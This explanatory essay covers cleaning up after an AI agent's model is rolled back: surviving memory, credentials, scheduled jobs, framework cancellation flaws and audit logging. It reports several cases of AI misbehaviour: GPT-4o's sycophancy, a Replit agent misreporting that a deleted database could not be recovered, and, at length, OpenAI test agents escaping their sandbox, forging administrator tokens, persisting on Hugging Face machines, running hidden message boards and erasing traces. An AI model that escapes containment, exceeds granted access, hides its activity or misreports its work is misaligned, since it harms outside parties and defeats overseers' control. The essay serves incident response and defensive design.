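# What remains of an AI agent's actions after its model is rolled back

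## What a model rollback changes and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, connected to software that lets it carry out tasks such as sending email, editing files or buying goods. In a model rollback, developers replace the version in service with an earlier one or withdraw it entirely, which they do when a new version behaves badly.

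A rollback changes what the agent does from then on but does not undo what it has already done. If the agent paid a false invoice on Tuesday and the developer restores the old model on Wednesday, the money is still gone. An effect is any change the agent caused outside the model, such as a payment, an edited file, or a sent message.

### The parts of an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as the model plus the components that give it basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding (the program that passes input to the model and executes the commands it writes). The paper treats tools as part of the agent's environment, along with the people and other agents it interacts with. A wider boundary is more practical for clean-up, because somebody has to deal with the tools and access rights too.

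| Part | What it is | After a model rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns input into output | The earlier version's weights take their place |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation | Changes only if the operator changes it as well |
| Scaffolding | The program around the model | Same as before, unless the operator changes it |
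| Memory | Notes and past conversations kept between sessions | Same as before, including whatever the faulty version wrote |
| Tools and credentials | Outside services the agent can use, and the passwords or keys that open them | Same as before; the keys still work |
| Scheduled tasks | Jobs that the agent set to run later | Same as before; they still run on time |
| Effects | Changes the agent has made in the world | Same as before |

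Most of the table follows from where each item is stored. The model's weights are files on the servers that run it. The agent's memory is in a database or a folder, and its scheduled tasks are in the scheduler of an operating system or a cloud service. Replacing the weights doesn't change the memory or the scheduled tasks.

The agent's memory deserves particular suspicion because even a sound model can take wrong actions based on false records. If the faulty version noted that a customer had agreed to automatic payments when they had not, the restored version will find that note and may act on it.

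Chan and colleagues also distinguish the agent from an agent instance, one running copy for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. A very large number of instances can use the same model version. The developer therefore rolls back the model once, but each instance has to be cleaned up separately, often at companies that had no part in the decision and may learn of it late.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal of April 2025

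OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, is a simple example of the gap between what a rollback changes and what it leaves in place. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Offline tests had looked good and a small user trial had gone well, so OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

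The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night its staff changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem but left the faulty weights in service. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The detection latency, the time between the first faulty action and its discovery, was about three days, and removing the faulty version took roughly two more.

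*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the matter, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time. The rollback did not undo the conversations they had already had or anything they had done as a result. If someone had sent a furious message to a relative with the chatbot's encouragement, it remained sent. Neither of OpenAI's posts estimates how often anything like that occurred. The remedies OpenAI listed were changes to training and system prompts, stronger guardrails, wider testing before release and more evaluations. The later post added a commitment to let behavioural problems block a launch. These measures all concern future behaviour, and none involves finding users who had acted on bad advice.

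Leaving a model's past effects alone after a rollback is easier to defend for a chatbot than for an agent. A chatbot mostly affects the world through a person's own decisions, and tracing those effects would mean searching private conversations and then asking people what they did next. An agent makes the payment or sends the message itself, so a bank or mail server probably holds a record.

OpenAI also reported that users' stored memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Rolling back the model's weights does not erase this memory.

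### Three things called rollback

Much confusion comes from a single word with several technical uses.

In a database, rollback undoes a transaction, which is a group of operations that must take effect together or not at all. Suppose a bank's program subtracts money from one account and crashes before adding it to another. The database software aborts the transaction and restores the first account's balance. It can erase the effect because it controls every value involved and the transaction has not yet committed, meaning its changes are not yet permanent. It cannot take back money already sent to another bank.

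In an agent framework, rollback usually means checkpoint restore, in which the software returns the agent's saved session to an earlier point. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists LangGraph, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's ADK among the products that let an operator rewind an agent and try again. The rewind restores local state but cannot undo actions on outside services. *ACRFence* notes that Google's documentation warns users about this limit.

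A model rollback leaves the database unchanged and doesn't necessarily rewind any session. An operator can restore an old model version and have it continue from the middle of the faulty version's conversation, or keep the current version and rewind the session by an hour. Because "we rolled it back" could refer to the model, the session or the database, it is worth asking which one was rolled back.

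The term is also confusing because Chan and colleagues use "rollbacks" for tools that void or undo an agent's actions, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent transaction. A model rollback does not undo the agent's actions.

### Internal state and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent at time *t* by a pair, (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E* is the epistemic state, which comprises the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. *W* is the world state, which comprises the changes its actions have made to the external environment. The agent's software can always roll back *E* by cutting the context off at an earlier point, but it can roll back *W* only in part, depending on which actions produced it.

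Cutting off the context removes the text the model is working from, but not notes that the agent saved to a file or passed to another agent. For clean-up, these notes belong with the world state, because someone has to find them.

Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes the instructions while the agent is at work, but their main argument also applies to replacing a faulty model. Once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what the user now wants, how hard it is to put right depends on the action and the tools available. A better planner, prompt or model cannot make it easier. The proof takes a few lines and follows almost directly from the definitions, so the result mostly spells out what the terms imply. It does show, however, that even a very good replacement model would not make the old effects go away.

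They also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring the difference between correcting an agent and cleaning up after it. Agents used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel or publish reports. Partway through, the agents received an instruction that contradicted something they had already done. Under one policy, the agent added the instruction to its task and continued, much as a restored model would. Under another, it first undid or compensated for its work from the earliest conflicting step onwards. A language model then rated the results from 1 to 5.

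With DeepSeek-V3, continuing without cleanup scored 2.78 on average, and cleaning up first scored 3.07. The gap was wide when the new instruction narrowed the task (1.92 against 2.72) and almost disappeared when it added a requirement (3.63 against 3.60). The average gap was also smaller with other models, at 0.18 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. I would not rely on these averages where real payments or customers are involved. Still, it makes sense that old effects do the most damage where they contradict the new aim.

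### The output commit problem

Long before language models, computer scientists met this boundary in distributed systems, where several computers exchange messages while working on one job. Such systems save checkpoints so they can resume after a crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) treats the outside world as a participant that cannot roll back, since a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the notes it has handed out.

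Take a purchasing agent that sends one message just before a rewind:

1. At 10:00 the software saves a checkpoint of the agent's session.
2. At 10:04 a request for forty chairs arrives, and at 10:05 the agent emails an order to a supplier.
3. At 10:06 the software crashes and restores the 10:00 checkpoint.
4. The session now contains no trace of an order, while the supplier's inbox contains one.

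Taken together, the two records show that the supplier received a message the agent has no record of sending. If the recipient had been another program in the same system, the recovery software could have resolved the contradiction by restoring that program to 10:00 as well, but it cannot do this to the supplier. Worse, the restored agent may order the chairs again, a fault that Zheng and colleagues reproduced with simulated payments.

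Elnozahy and colleagues credit the 1985 work of Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini for the output commit problem. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sends that message, whatever fails afterwards. In the example, the software would write the 10:04 request to durable storage before sending the email. After the crash, it would start from the 10:00 checkpoint and replay the stored request to recreate the order.

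Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes a longer chain. One computer processes an input and sends a message to a second computer, which then produces output for a printer. The second computer has saved its own input, but it holds the output back until the first computer has saved the input that began the chain. If the first computer crashes before then and loses that input, the output depends on an event that the recovered system no longer contains, and the system can discard the output before it is printed.

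This protection delays every outgoing message until its history is safe. Elnozahy and colleagues confine their survey to components that fail by stopping, but an agent's faulty model version can keep running and producing wrong orders, each with a complete and recoverable history. A system that follows the 1985 rule exactly will release them all. The rule keeps a system's memory consistent with its past output, but it doesn't ensure that the output is right. A person or some other check has to determine that before the message leaves.

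### Restoration, compensation and the work that follows

Effects that have already left the agent can sometimes be remedied by restoration or compensation. Restoration returns the affected thing to its exact earlier state, as when someone deletes an unwanted file the agent created. Compensation makes up for an effect without erasing it, as when the agent books the wrong train and someone cancels the ticket and pays a fee. The traveller can then book again, but the fee is spent and the railway's records show both the booking and its cancellation. Zhai and colleagues require only that compensation leave the world in an acceptable state, which raises the question of who has to accept it. Their full classification also distinguishes effects that allow neither remedy.

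After a model rollback, then, the remaining work runs roughly in this order:

1. **Stop what still runs.** Scheduled tasks and live credentials can go on producing effects under the restored model, and nobody can finish counting effects while new ones arrive.
2. **Find out what the agent did.** The best evidence is an audit log, a record outside the agent's control that shows each action, its target, its time and the authority behind it.
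3. **Sort the effects by who can undo them and until when.** Each party has an undo window, the time after an action during which it can still reverse it. A payment whose window closes this afternoon cannot wait until the inventory is complete.
4. **Restore what has an exact earlier state.** Other people may have made legitimate changes to the same files or records since, and a careless restoration would wipe those out.
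5. **Compensate for the rest.** This often needs the cooperation of a counterparty, the outside person or organisation on the other side of a payment, contract or message.
6. **Restart the agent.** It needs an accurate account of what has already happened, including the corrections, or it may repeat a completed step or reverse a repair.

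## Stopping what the old version left running

After a model rollback, the first task is to stop the effects that are still arriving, because each new one adds to the repairs. Effects can accumulate within hours, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed. Agents under test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and datasets. On 19 July, other agents in the same series of tests were still at work inside OpenAI's own network. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account in those five and a half hours.

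An agent has no single off-switch because its activity is spread across a model, tools, cloud services and other companies' systems. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of the power to interrupt dangerous systems, warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 retained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, people usually lacked the technical means in cases involving agentic systems, and the legal authority in cases such as deepfakes and fraud. The incidents were all reported as harmful, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often operators stop an agent in time.

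### What outlives the model

The table covers six things that can continue to work or mislead after the model that created them is rolled back. A sub-agent is a helper that the main agent starts to do part of its task.

| What survives | Who can stop it | How | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued actions | Whoever runs the queue, which may be an outside mail or payment service | Pause the programs that take jobs from the queue, then withdraw the agent's jobs | Add a harmless test job and confirm that nothing picks it up |
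| Scheduled jobs | The owner of the machine, cloud account or application that holds the schedule | Save a copy of each entry, then disable it | Read the schedule again, and look for new runs after the next due time |
| Sub-agents | The operator of the platform on which each one runs | Block new launches, then end each process | List running processes and recent model requests by the task that started them |
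| Issued credentials | The service that issued them, usually through the customer's administrator | Revoke keys, tokens and open sessions | Try an old credential and confirm that the service refuses it |
| Accounts on outside services | The account holder or the provider | Suspend the account, end its sessions and disconnect linked applications | Ask the provider for activity since the suspension |
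| Memory | The operator of the memory store | Hide suspect entries from the agent | Search the store and its summaries, and see what the restored model retrieves |

A queued action takes effect some time after the model decides on it. A faulty version might decide at noon to email 2,000 customers through a mail service that sends the messages in batches until evening. If the operator replaces the model at one o'clock, most of the emails will still go out unless someone with access to the mail service stops them.

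An open approval request is also a queued action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the programs that run agents' commands, lists a failure in which the agent is stopped but a request stays on screen, and the step runs when a user clicks "Allow". An operator should therefore close open requests as well as clear the queue.

A few days without activity don't show that all scheduled jobs have stopped, because some may run only once a month. Sub-agents are easy to miss when they run on another platform under their own credentials. Accounts that the agent opened itself can be even harder to find. The company may find them by checking its mailbox for sign-up confirmations and its card statements for subscriptions that nobody remembers ordering.

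Revoking one credential can leave others working. Changing a password leaves existing sessions open on some services. Many systems also issue signed tokens, which other servers accept until they expire, without checking with the issuer. In the OpenAI incident, agents obtained some tokens that were valid for a year. If an agent has copied the key that signs the tokens, revoking them one by one achieves little, because anyone with the key can make more.

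On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found signing-key material and code for forging tokens that earlier agents, running a different model, had left in a part of an internal store that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. They could do this without any memory of the earlier agents' work because they could read what those agents had left behind. A restored model could gain access the same way, so the operator has to replace the signing key and remove the copies.

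### Stop commands that leave work running

Even when an operator finds every process, the stop command may not stop them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test in which someone interrupted a 30-second command. The program immediately displayed "aborted before completion", but the command kept running until it finished. This happened in all three trials.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examines six open-source agent frameworks for this gap, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and presents SoundGate, a program meant to close it. Its companion paper, *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), covers what happens when a stopped run continues.

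Khan used small workflows without a language model, so that only the framework could affect the outcome. Each tool wrote one log entry when its action became irreversible. A cancellation failed the test if the entry appeared after the caller had been told that the run had stopped.

None of the six frameworks passed every test. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread (a separate line of execution inside the program) still took effect after the cancellation. Tools written as coroutines, which hand back control at set points, stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even these tools ran to completion.

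Results for timeouts varied more. With LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework, effects could still occur after the caller had received a timeout error. CrewAI delivered the error only after the late work had finished. LlamaIndex Workflows passed, and the OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers set its built-in timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. The last two results suggest that the problem is avoidable.

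Approval pauses had a more serious fault. In the five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, the pause held back that action but not others launched in the same step. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when this happens. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 that came in later steps or depended on the approval did. If a person rejects a plan to refund a customer and close the account, one of those actions may already have happened.

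It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Real models driving unmodified frameworks triggered the fault in 215 of 1,200 runs. But on the more natural customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

The cancellation result is more useful for clean-up. Khan puts the damage from a failed cancellation at one effect in flight per run, so an operator who cancels 800 runs has up to 800 late effects to look for. The practical answer is to wait until the slowest tool could have finished, and then check the outside services instead of trusting the framework's status page.

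Developers can also make tools easier to stop. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running jobs. A blocking task that never reported its progress still took effect after the cancellation. The same task stopped in time when it sent regular progress signals, because Temporal uses those signals to deliver the cancellation.

SoundGate is a gate outside the framework that every effect has to pass through. It holds actions while an approval is pending and refuses any that arrive from a cancelled run. It blocked every failure that Khan measured and added about a millisecond to each write. The guarantee applies only if tools have no other route to the outside world, such as writing straight to a shared folder. Khan designed both the tests and the gate, so an independent replication would be useful.

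### A false note that survives the rollback

Contaminated memory has no process to end, so it needs a different kind of clean-up from a running job. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep records between sessions in *Always-On Agents*. They found that researchers had put more effort into storing and retrieving such records than into governing or recovering them, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". Their survey maps research papers, and they don't claim it is exhaustive, so a buyer can't use it to determine whether a particular product has rollback.

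Ding and colleagues' definition of persistent state includes remembered facts, lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, credentials, and outside effects that trace back to the agent's records. A rollback could therefore apply to the agent's internal state, the workflow built on it, or the external effects. Deleting a false note repairs only the internal state. Someone still has to cancel the tasks the agent planned because of the note and recover any money it has already paid.

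Suppose an agent pays a publisher's suppliers, and company rules require a phone call before it uses new bank details:

1. On Monday the faulty version receives an email that asks it to change the bank account of Halden Print, a regular supplier. It stores a note that Halden confirmed the change by phone, although no call took place.
2. On Tuesday night a maintenance job condenses the week's notes into supplier profiles. Halden's profile now lists the new account as verified.
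3. On Wednesday the developer restores the earlier model.
4. On Thursday an invoice arrives from Halden. The restored model retrieves the profile, finds a verified account and pays the money into it.

The restored model follows the rule correctly because nothing in the profile shows that the details are new. Deleting Monday's note on Wednesday would not have prevented the payment, because Tuesday's job had already copied the error. Ding and colleagues describe how the contents of a deleted record can remain in material derived from it, and how an old summary can override fresh evidence if the agent's search ranks it higher.

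In a safer repair, the operator hides every entry the faulty version wrote from its first known error onward, along with every summary that drew on those entries, and keeps the originals as evidence. An employee then rings Halden on a number from an old contract. Restoring the whole memory from Sunday's backup would be quicker, but it would also remove Tuesday's genuine notes, perhaps including one recording that a customer had withdrawn consent to automatic payments.

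To check the repair, the operator can give the restored model a copy of the invoice with payments switched off and see which account it proposes. A search for the new account number should also cover summaries, search indexes and any folder the agent shares with others. This work is much easier if each entry records its source, date and the model version that wrote it. Without those details, the operator may have to treat everything from the affected period as suspect.

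### The order of the stop

If an agent is sending money to the wrong accounts, someone should revoke its payment credential at once and deal with the resulting disorder afterwards. In less urgent cases, the order of shutdown deserves some thought. Perez gives the example of process plants, where trained staff shut equipment down in sequence because an abrupt shutdown can cause the release they want to prevent.

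The usual danger in stopping an agent is half-finished work. An agent might have charged 300 customers but created shipping orders for only 180 when its access ends. The other 120 have paid for goods that nobody will send. If the company's refund program uses the same credential, revoking it disables that program too. Staff should first create a separate credential for the repair work, then either complete the remaining orders or refund them.

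Stopping what the old version left running can also destroy evidence. Ending a process erases whatever it held only in working memory, rebuilding a machine wipes its disk, and deleting an account can remove its history. Operators can avoid most of this loss by suspending the account instead of deleting it, copying the disk before the rebuild, and exporting the list of jobs before clearing it. Waiting also puts evidence at risk, because an agent left running may remove traces of its own activity. In its daily breakdown, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists clean-up among the agents' activities on the last day.

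A reasonable default is to pause schedules, queues and launches first so that no new work starts. Staff can then revoke the credentials that allow payments, messages, deletions and software releases, since these actions are the hardest to undo. After that, they can copy logs and disks, end the remaining processes, revoke all other credentials and run the checks in the table. Regulation offers little help. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

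### The Hugging Face clean-up

OpenAI had already cleaned up after its agents once before they reached Hugging Face. In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used it to exchange messages. An alert on 27 June led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents' heavy use brought the service down on 4 July. The next day staff took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 6 July, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

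On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. According to OpenAI's report, the agents' model had been in training during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI had repaired the service but kept the model. This fix was no more complete than a model rollback, which reverts the model but does not repair the service.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. On 16 July 2026, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that it had closed the vulnerability, removed the intruder's footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It had also revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It had found no tampering with public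 models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data. The alert came two days later, and in the first hours of 20 July OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company.

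The responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and that OpenAI's server name had turned up in its own investigation. The two companies only then realised, a week after the intrusion had ended, that they were probably working on the same incident. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files, the companies might have taken longer to find the connection.

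Withdrawing the research model behind most of the intrusion took several more days:

- **23 July:** OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family, and they locked its weights.
- **25 July:** The company stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it.
- **29 July:** Staff found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had seen little traffic.

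The version found on 29 July shows why a shutdown needs an inventory of copies as well as activity monitoring, since a rarely used copy produces little activity to detect. OpenAI also moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI had run in the tests with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part in the intrusion.

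None of these steps could clean up anyone else's systems. Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and taken credentials for its private network, cloud services, code repositories and messaging platform. They had installed a program there that checked for new commands every five seconds and could keep checking after the model stopped issuing them. They had also enrolled an outside computer in the private network. Replacing the enrolment key does not necessarily remove a computer that has already joined, so someone may have to remove it separately.

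Other people also had to clean up after the agents. The agents had collected 14 Hugging Face users' tokens that were already exposed online, along with dozens of keys to third-party services. They had stored stolen material in an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, though Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure.

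OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the intrusion on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The investigators drew on the agents' logs, which they recovered from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that the agents had used. In noze's breakdown, 7,677 of the actions took place on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face said its repairs include alerts that now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

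The investigators used language models to sort through the log and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The total covers only the actions they recovered, so the true number may be higher.

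## Reconstructing what the agent did from logs

Once new effects have stopped, someone has to turn a statement such as "this version was faulty from Monday to Wednesday" into a list of payments, messages and changed files. Asking the agent is not enough, because its session may have lost part of the history and its account can be wrong. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit told a user that a deleted database could not be recovered when it could. Hugging Face's investigators used logs they recovered from the agents' own sandbox, but other operators may not be able to recover such logs. Keeping an audit log makes the work far less dependent on that kind of recovery.

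### From a faulty version to a list of effects

Filtering logs by date alone is unreliable because versions overlap. During both the rollout and the withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, some users had the old version and others had the new one. A search by date would include the sound version's actions and could miss those of an instance that switched back late.

An operator with a good log can build the list in five steps:

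1. **Select by model version.** Pull every entry that the faulty version produced, whatever its date.
2. **Set aside the look-ups.** Entries in which the agent only read something need no repair, unless it sent private data to an outside service in the process.
3. **Follow the consequences forward.** Add later actions that relied on anything the faulty version wrote, including actions by the restored model.
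4. **Mark the actions with no recorded outcome.** They may or may not have happened.
5. **Compare the list with outside records.** Bank statements, mail server logs and code repositories can confirm an effect. They can also reveal one that the agent's log missed.

The Halden Print case shows why the third step matters. A search for the faulty version's actions would find Monday's false note but miss Thursday's payment, which the restored model made because of that note.

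### One entry, field by field

The table shows how a log might record Thursday's payment. Build 42 is the faulty version and build 41 the restored one.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 8112, Thursday 10:42:07 UTC | When did the agent act, and in what order? |
| Model version | Build 41 | Did the faulty version do this? |
| Agent and session | Invoice agent, session 5530 | Which running copy acted, and what else did it do? |
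| Acted for | The publisher's accounts department | Whose money or authority did it use? |
| Tool and arguments | Bank transfer of €4,180 to Halden Print, account ending 0927, request key P-8112 | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Prior state | Invoice 2291 unpaid; last payment to Halden went to an account ending 3316 | What was true before? |
| Result | Bank accepted the transfer at 10:42:09 | What happened? |
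| Outside reference | TR-55071 | How can the bank find the payment? |
| Approval | Standing rule for verified suppliers up to €5,000; no person asked | Who or what allowed it? |
| Relied on | Entry 7719, Halden's supplier profile | Which earlier record led to it? |
| Later actions | Entry 8160, an email telling Halden that the invoice is paid | What else needs correcting? |

The software can't fill in the last row when it writes the entry, because the email doesn't exist yet. It finds the email later by searching for entries that list 8112 under "relied on". The same links lead backwards from the payment to Tuesday's profile and then to Monday's note, which build 42 wrote. An investigator might also notice from the prior state that Halden's account number had changed.

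*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a similar set of fields. It adds the chain of delegation at the time of the call, meaning which person or agent had passed the task and its permissions to which other agent. According to the paper, links between entries are the most expensive part to record and search at scale. A firm could save money by recording the links only for actions that change something, since it may have to repair those changes.

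*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would have developers log the agent's reasoning too, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. This could help explain a mistake, but the list of effects depends more on the arguments and outcomes of the agent's tool calls. It makes developers responsible for building the logging, and the companies that deploy the agent responsible for configuring and protecting it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the program that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent, even across company boundaries.

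Ding and colleagues argue that outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes one way to do this, in an experimental system for running agents. For every model call, the system records which stored items it gave the model, which it left out, and whether it shortened any. An investigator could use these records to find every call that included Monday's note. The records wouldn't prove that the note changed the model's decision, so some of the actions that followed those calls may turn out to be harmless.

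### Which version and which agent acted

Providers often offer a model under an alias, a fixed name that can point to different weights over time, so a product name doesn't always identify a model version. In *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, Creadore's (2026) study of an agent system called Praxa, the records contain the aliases of the requested models but no permanent identifier for the exact versions. Creadore acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove which version ran.

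An operator should log the most exact model identifier that the provider returns. If the provider returns only an alias, the time of the call and the provider's deployment history may be enough to identify the version. The log needs a version for every model call, because some software switches to a backup model mid-session.

It can also be hard to tell which agent acted. If five agents pay suppliers through one bank login, the bank's record shows the login, the amount and the time, but not which agent made the request. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They note that an ordinary login already attributes an agent's actions to the account's user. The bank therefore knows whom to call, but the company still has to work out which agent was responsible.

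Giving each agent its own credential largely solves this problem, and it lets staff cut off one agent without stopping the others. Where a bank allows only one login, a separate program called a broker can hold it. The agents send their requests to the broker, which logs which session sent each one and puts the request key in the payment reference. The same key then appears in the company's log and on the bank statement. Praxa has such a broker, and its models never hold the credentials for outside services.

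Without such preparation, staff have to match payments to sessions by amount, recipient, time and perhaps network address. They may be unable to tell apart two agents that paid the same supplier within seconds of each other. Any payment that could have come from the faulty version should stay on the list, with a note that the attribution is a guess, until someone has checked it.

### Recording the intention before the receipt

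A reliable log needs an intention record before each action and a receipt after it. Without the intention record, a crash between the action and its receipt leaves an effect with no entry, and without the receipt, nobody can tell from the log whether the action took place. Writing to the log before acting resembles Strom and Yemini's rule that a system should save before it sends.

Before Agent libOS contacts an outside service, it saves the intended action in its database and, in the same step, reserves any approval that covers only a limited number of uses. Just before making contact, it checks again that the permission, recipient and data still match what it recorded. Afterwards it records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.

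A crash can interrupt this sequence at several points. If the restarted software finds no recorded intention, it never sent the request by this route. If it finds one and can establish that sending never began, it abandons the request and releases the approval. If sending may have begun, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the request. It also treats a single-use approval as used, so nobody can pay twice with it.

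Praxa also distinguishes a service's acknowledgement of an action from the action's effect. A mail server can accept a message and then fail to deliver it, and a bank can accept a transfer that it later rejects. Praxa labels an action "dispatched" until a separate check of the outside system shows that it took effect. Creadore requires this check to use a route that doesn't just repeat the original response. If the check is inconclusive, the action stays uncertain.

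### When no receipt arrives

Suppose the faulty version tried to pay a paper merchant €900 on Tuesday at 16:20. The log shows the intended payment, with request key P-7640, but no outcome, because the session then crashed. The request may never have left the company, the bank may have refused it, or the bank may have paid and its reply got lost. The log would look the same in all three cases.

If staff retry the payment and the bank had already made it, the merchant receives €1,800. If they try to reverse it by deducting €900 from the next invoice, and the bank had never paid, the merchant is €900 short. They need to look up P-7640 in the bank's records before they do either:

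- **The bank shows a completed payment.** Staff add the missing receipt as a new entry and put the payment on the list of effects.
- **The bank shows a refusal.** They record that the action failed. There is nothing to reverse.
- **The bank shows nothing.** The request may still be in a queue. Staff wait until the bank can confirm that it neither has the request nor will process it later.
- **The bank can't say.** The outcome remains unknown, and somebody has to pursue it by phone or check with the merchant.

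Zhang does not count a missing response or the death of the process as evidence that an action didn't happen. After a crash, Agent libOS can query an outside service, but only if a developer has written a look-up for that service. Otherwise, the uncertain action waits for a person to resolve it.

### How far the tests of these designs go

Zhang tested Agent libOS with 33 scripted tasks. All of them succeeded, none of the 119 effects was unauthorised, and every effect that the tests could confirm had a matching audit record. Three simpler set-ups scored zero for audit records, but Zhang had deliberately left parts of the system out of them, so the contrast is little evidence of how rival products would perform.

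The crash tests are more relevant to missing receipts. Zhang interrupted the software at six points around an outside call and compared the results with a separate ledger of what the simulated service had received. In every case, the system sent the call no more than once and left uncertain work for an operator, as the test required. In a larger test, it recovered all 1,000 unfinished entries from a history of 100,000. Twelve runs with a real language model also met their safety and task requirements, though all used the same model configuration. The outside services were local test versions, and a bank that answers late or keeps poor records would be a harder test.

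Creadore reports that Praxa passed all 1,027 unit tests, along with 89 tests in a second software environment. Creadore ran these tests, which check whether the code follows its own rules. The raw results are unavailable, and the code that authorises and carries out actions is private.

A separate trial used 12 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, with three attempts at each. The agent passed 17 of 36 attempts both with and without an added layer of planning, self-checking and recovery. With the layer, it used 37 per cent more input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 51 per cent more output tokens. The trial is weak evidence about checking a bank's records, because the layer relied on the same model to check its own work.

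The more useful experiment would test whether Praxa reduces false claims of success, using 420 scenarios that include lost replies and false acknowledgements. It hadn't begun when Creadore revised the paper on 27 July 2026. Until someone runs it, the case for Praxa's outside check rests on the design's logic, which is sound, rather than on measured results.

### Detecting changes to the log

An agent with enough access could edit the record of what it did. Chained hashes make such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, each entry's hash covers the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

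*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, and SHA-256 is a standard method for computing hashes. If someone changes the account number in entry 8112 to hide the misdirected payment, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash too, entry 8113 no longer matches, because it contains the old one. A program that recomputes the chain from the beginning will find the first mismatch.

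Someone who controls the whole database can recompute every hash from 8112 onwards and produce a consistent forgery. To expose this, the operator regularly copies the latest hash to storage that neither the agent nor the database's administrator can alter. If the operator does so every hour, a forger can still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries. Checking the chain also won't reveal an action that nobody logged, or a statement that was false when the software first recorded it.

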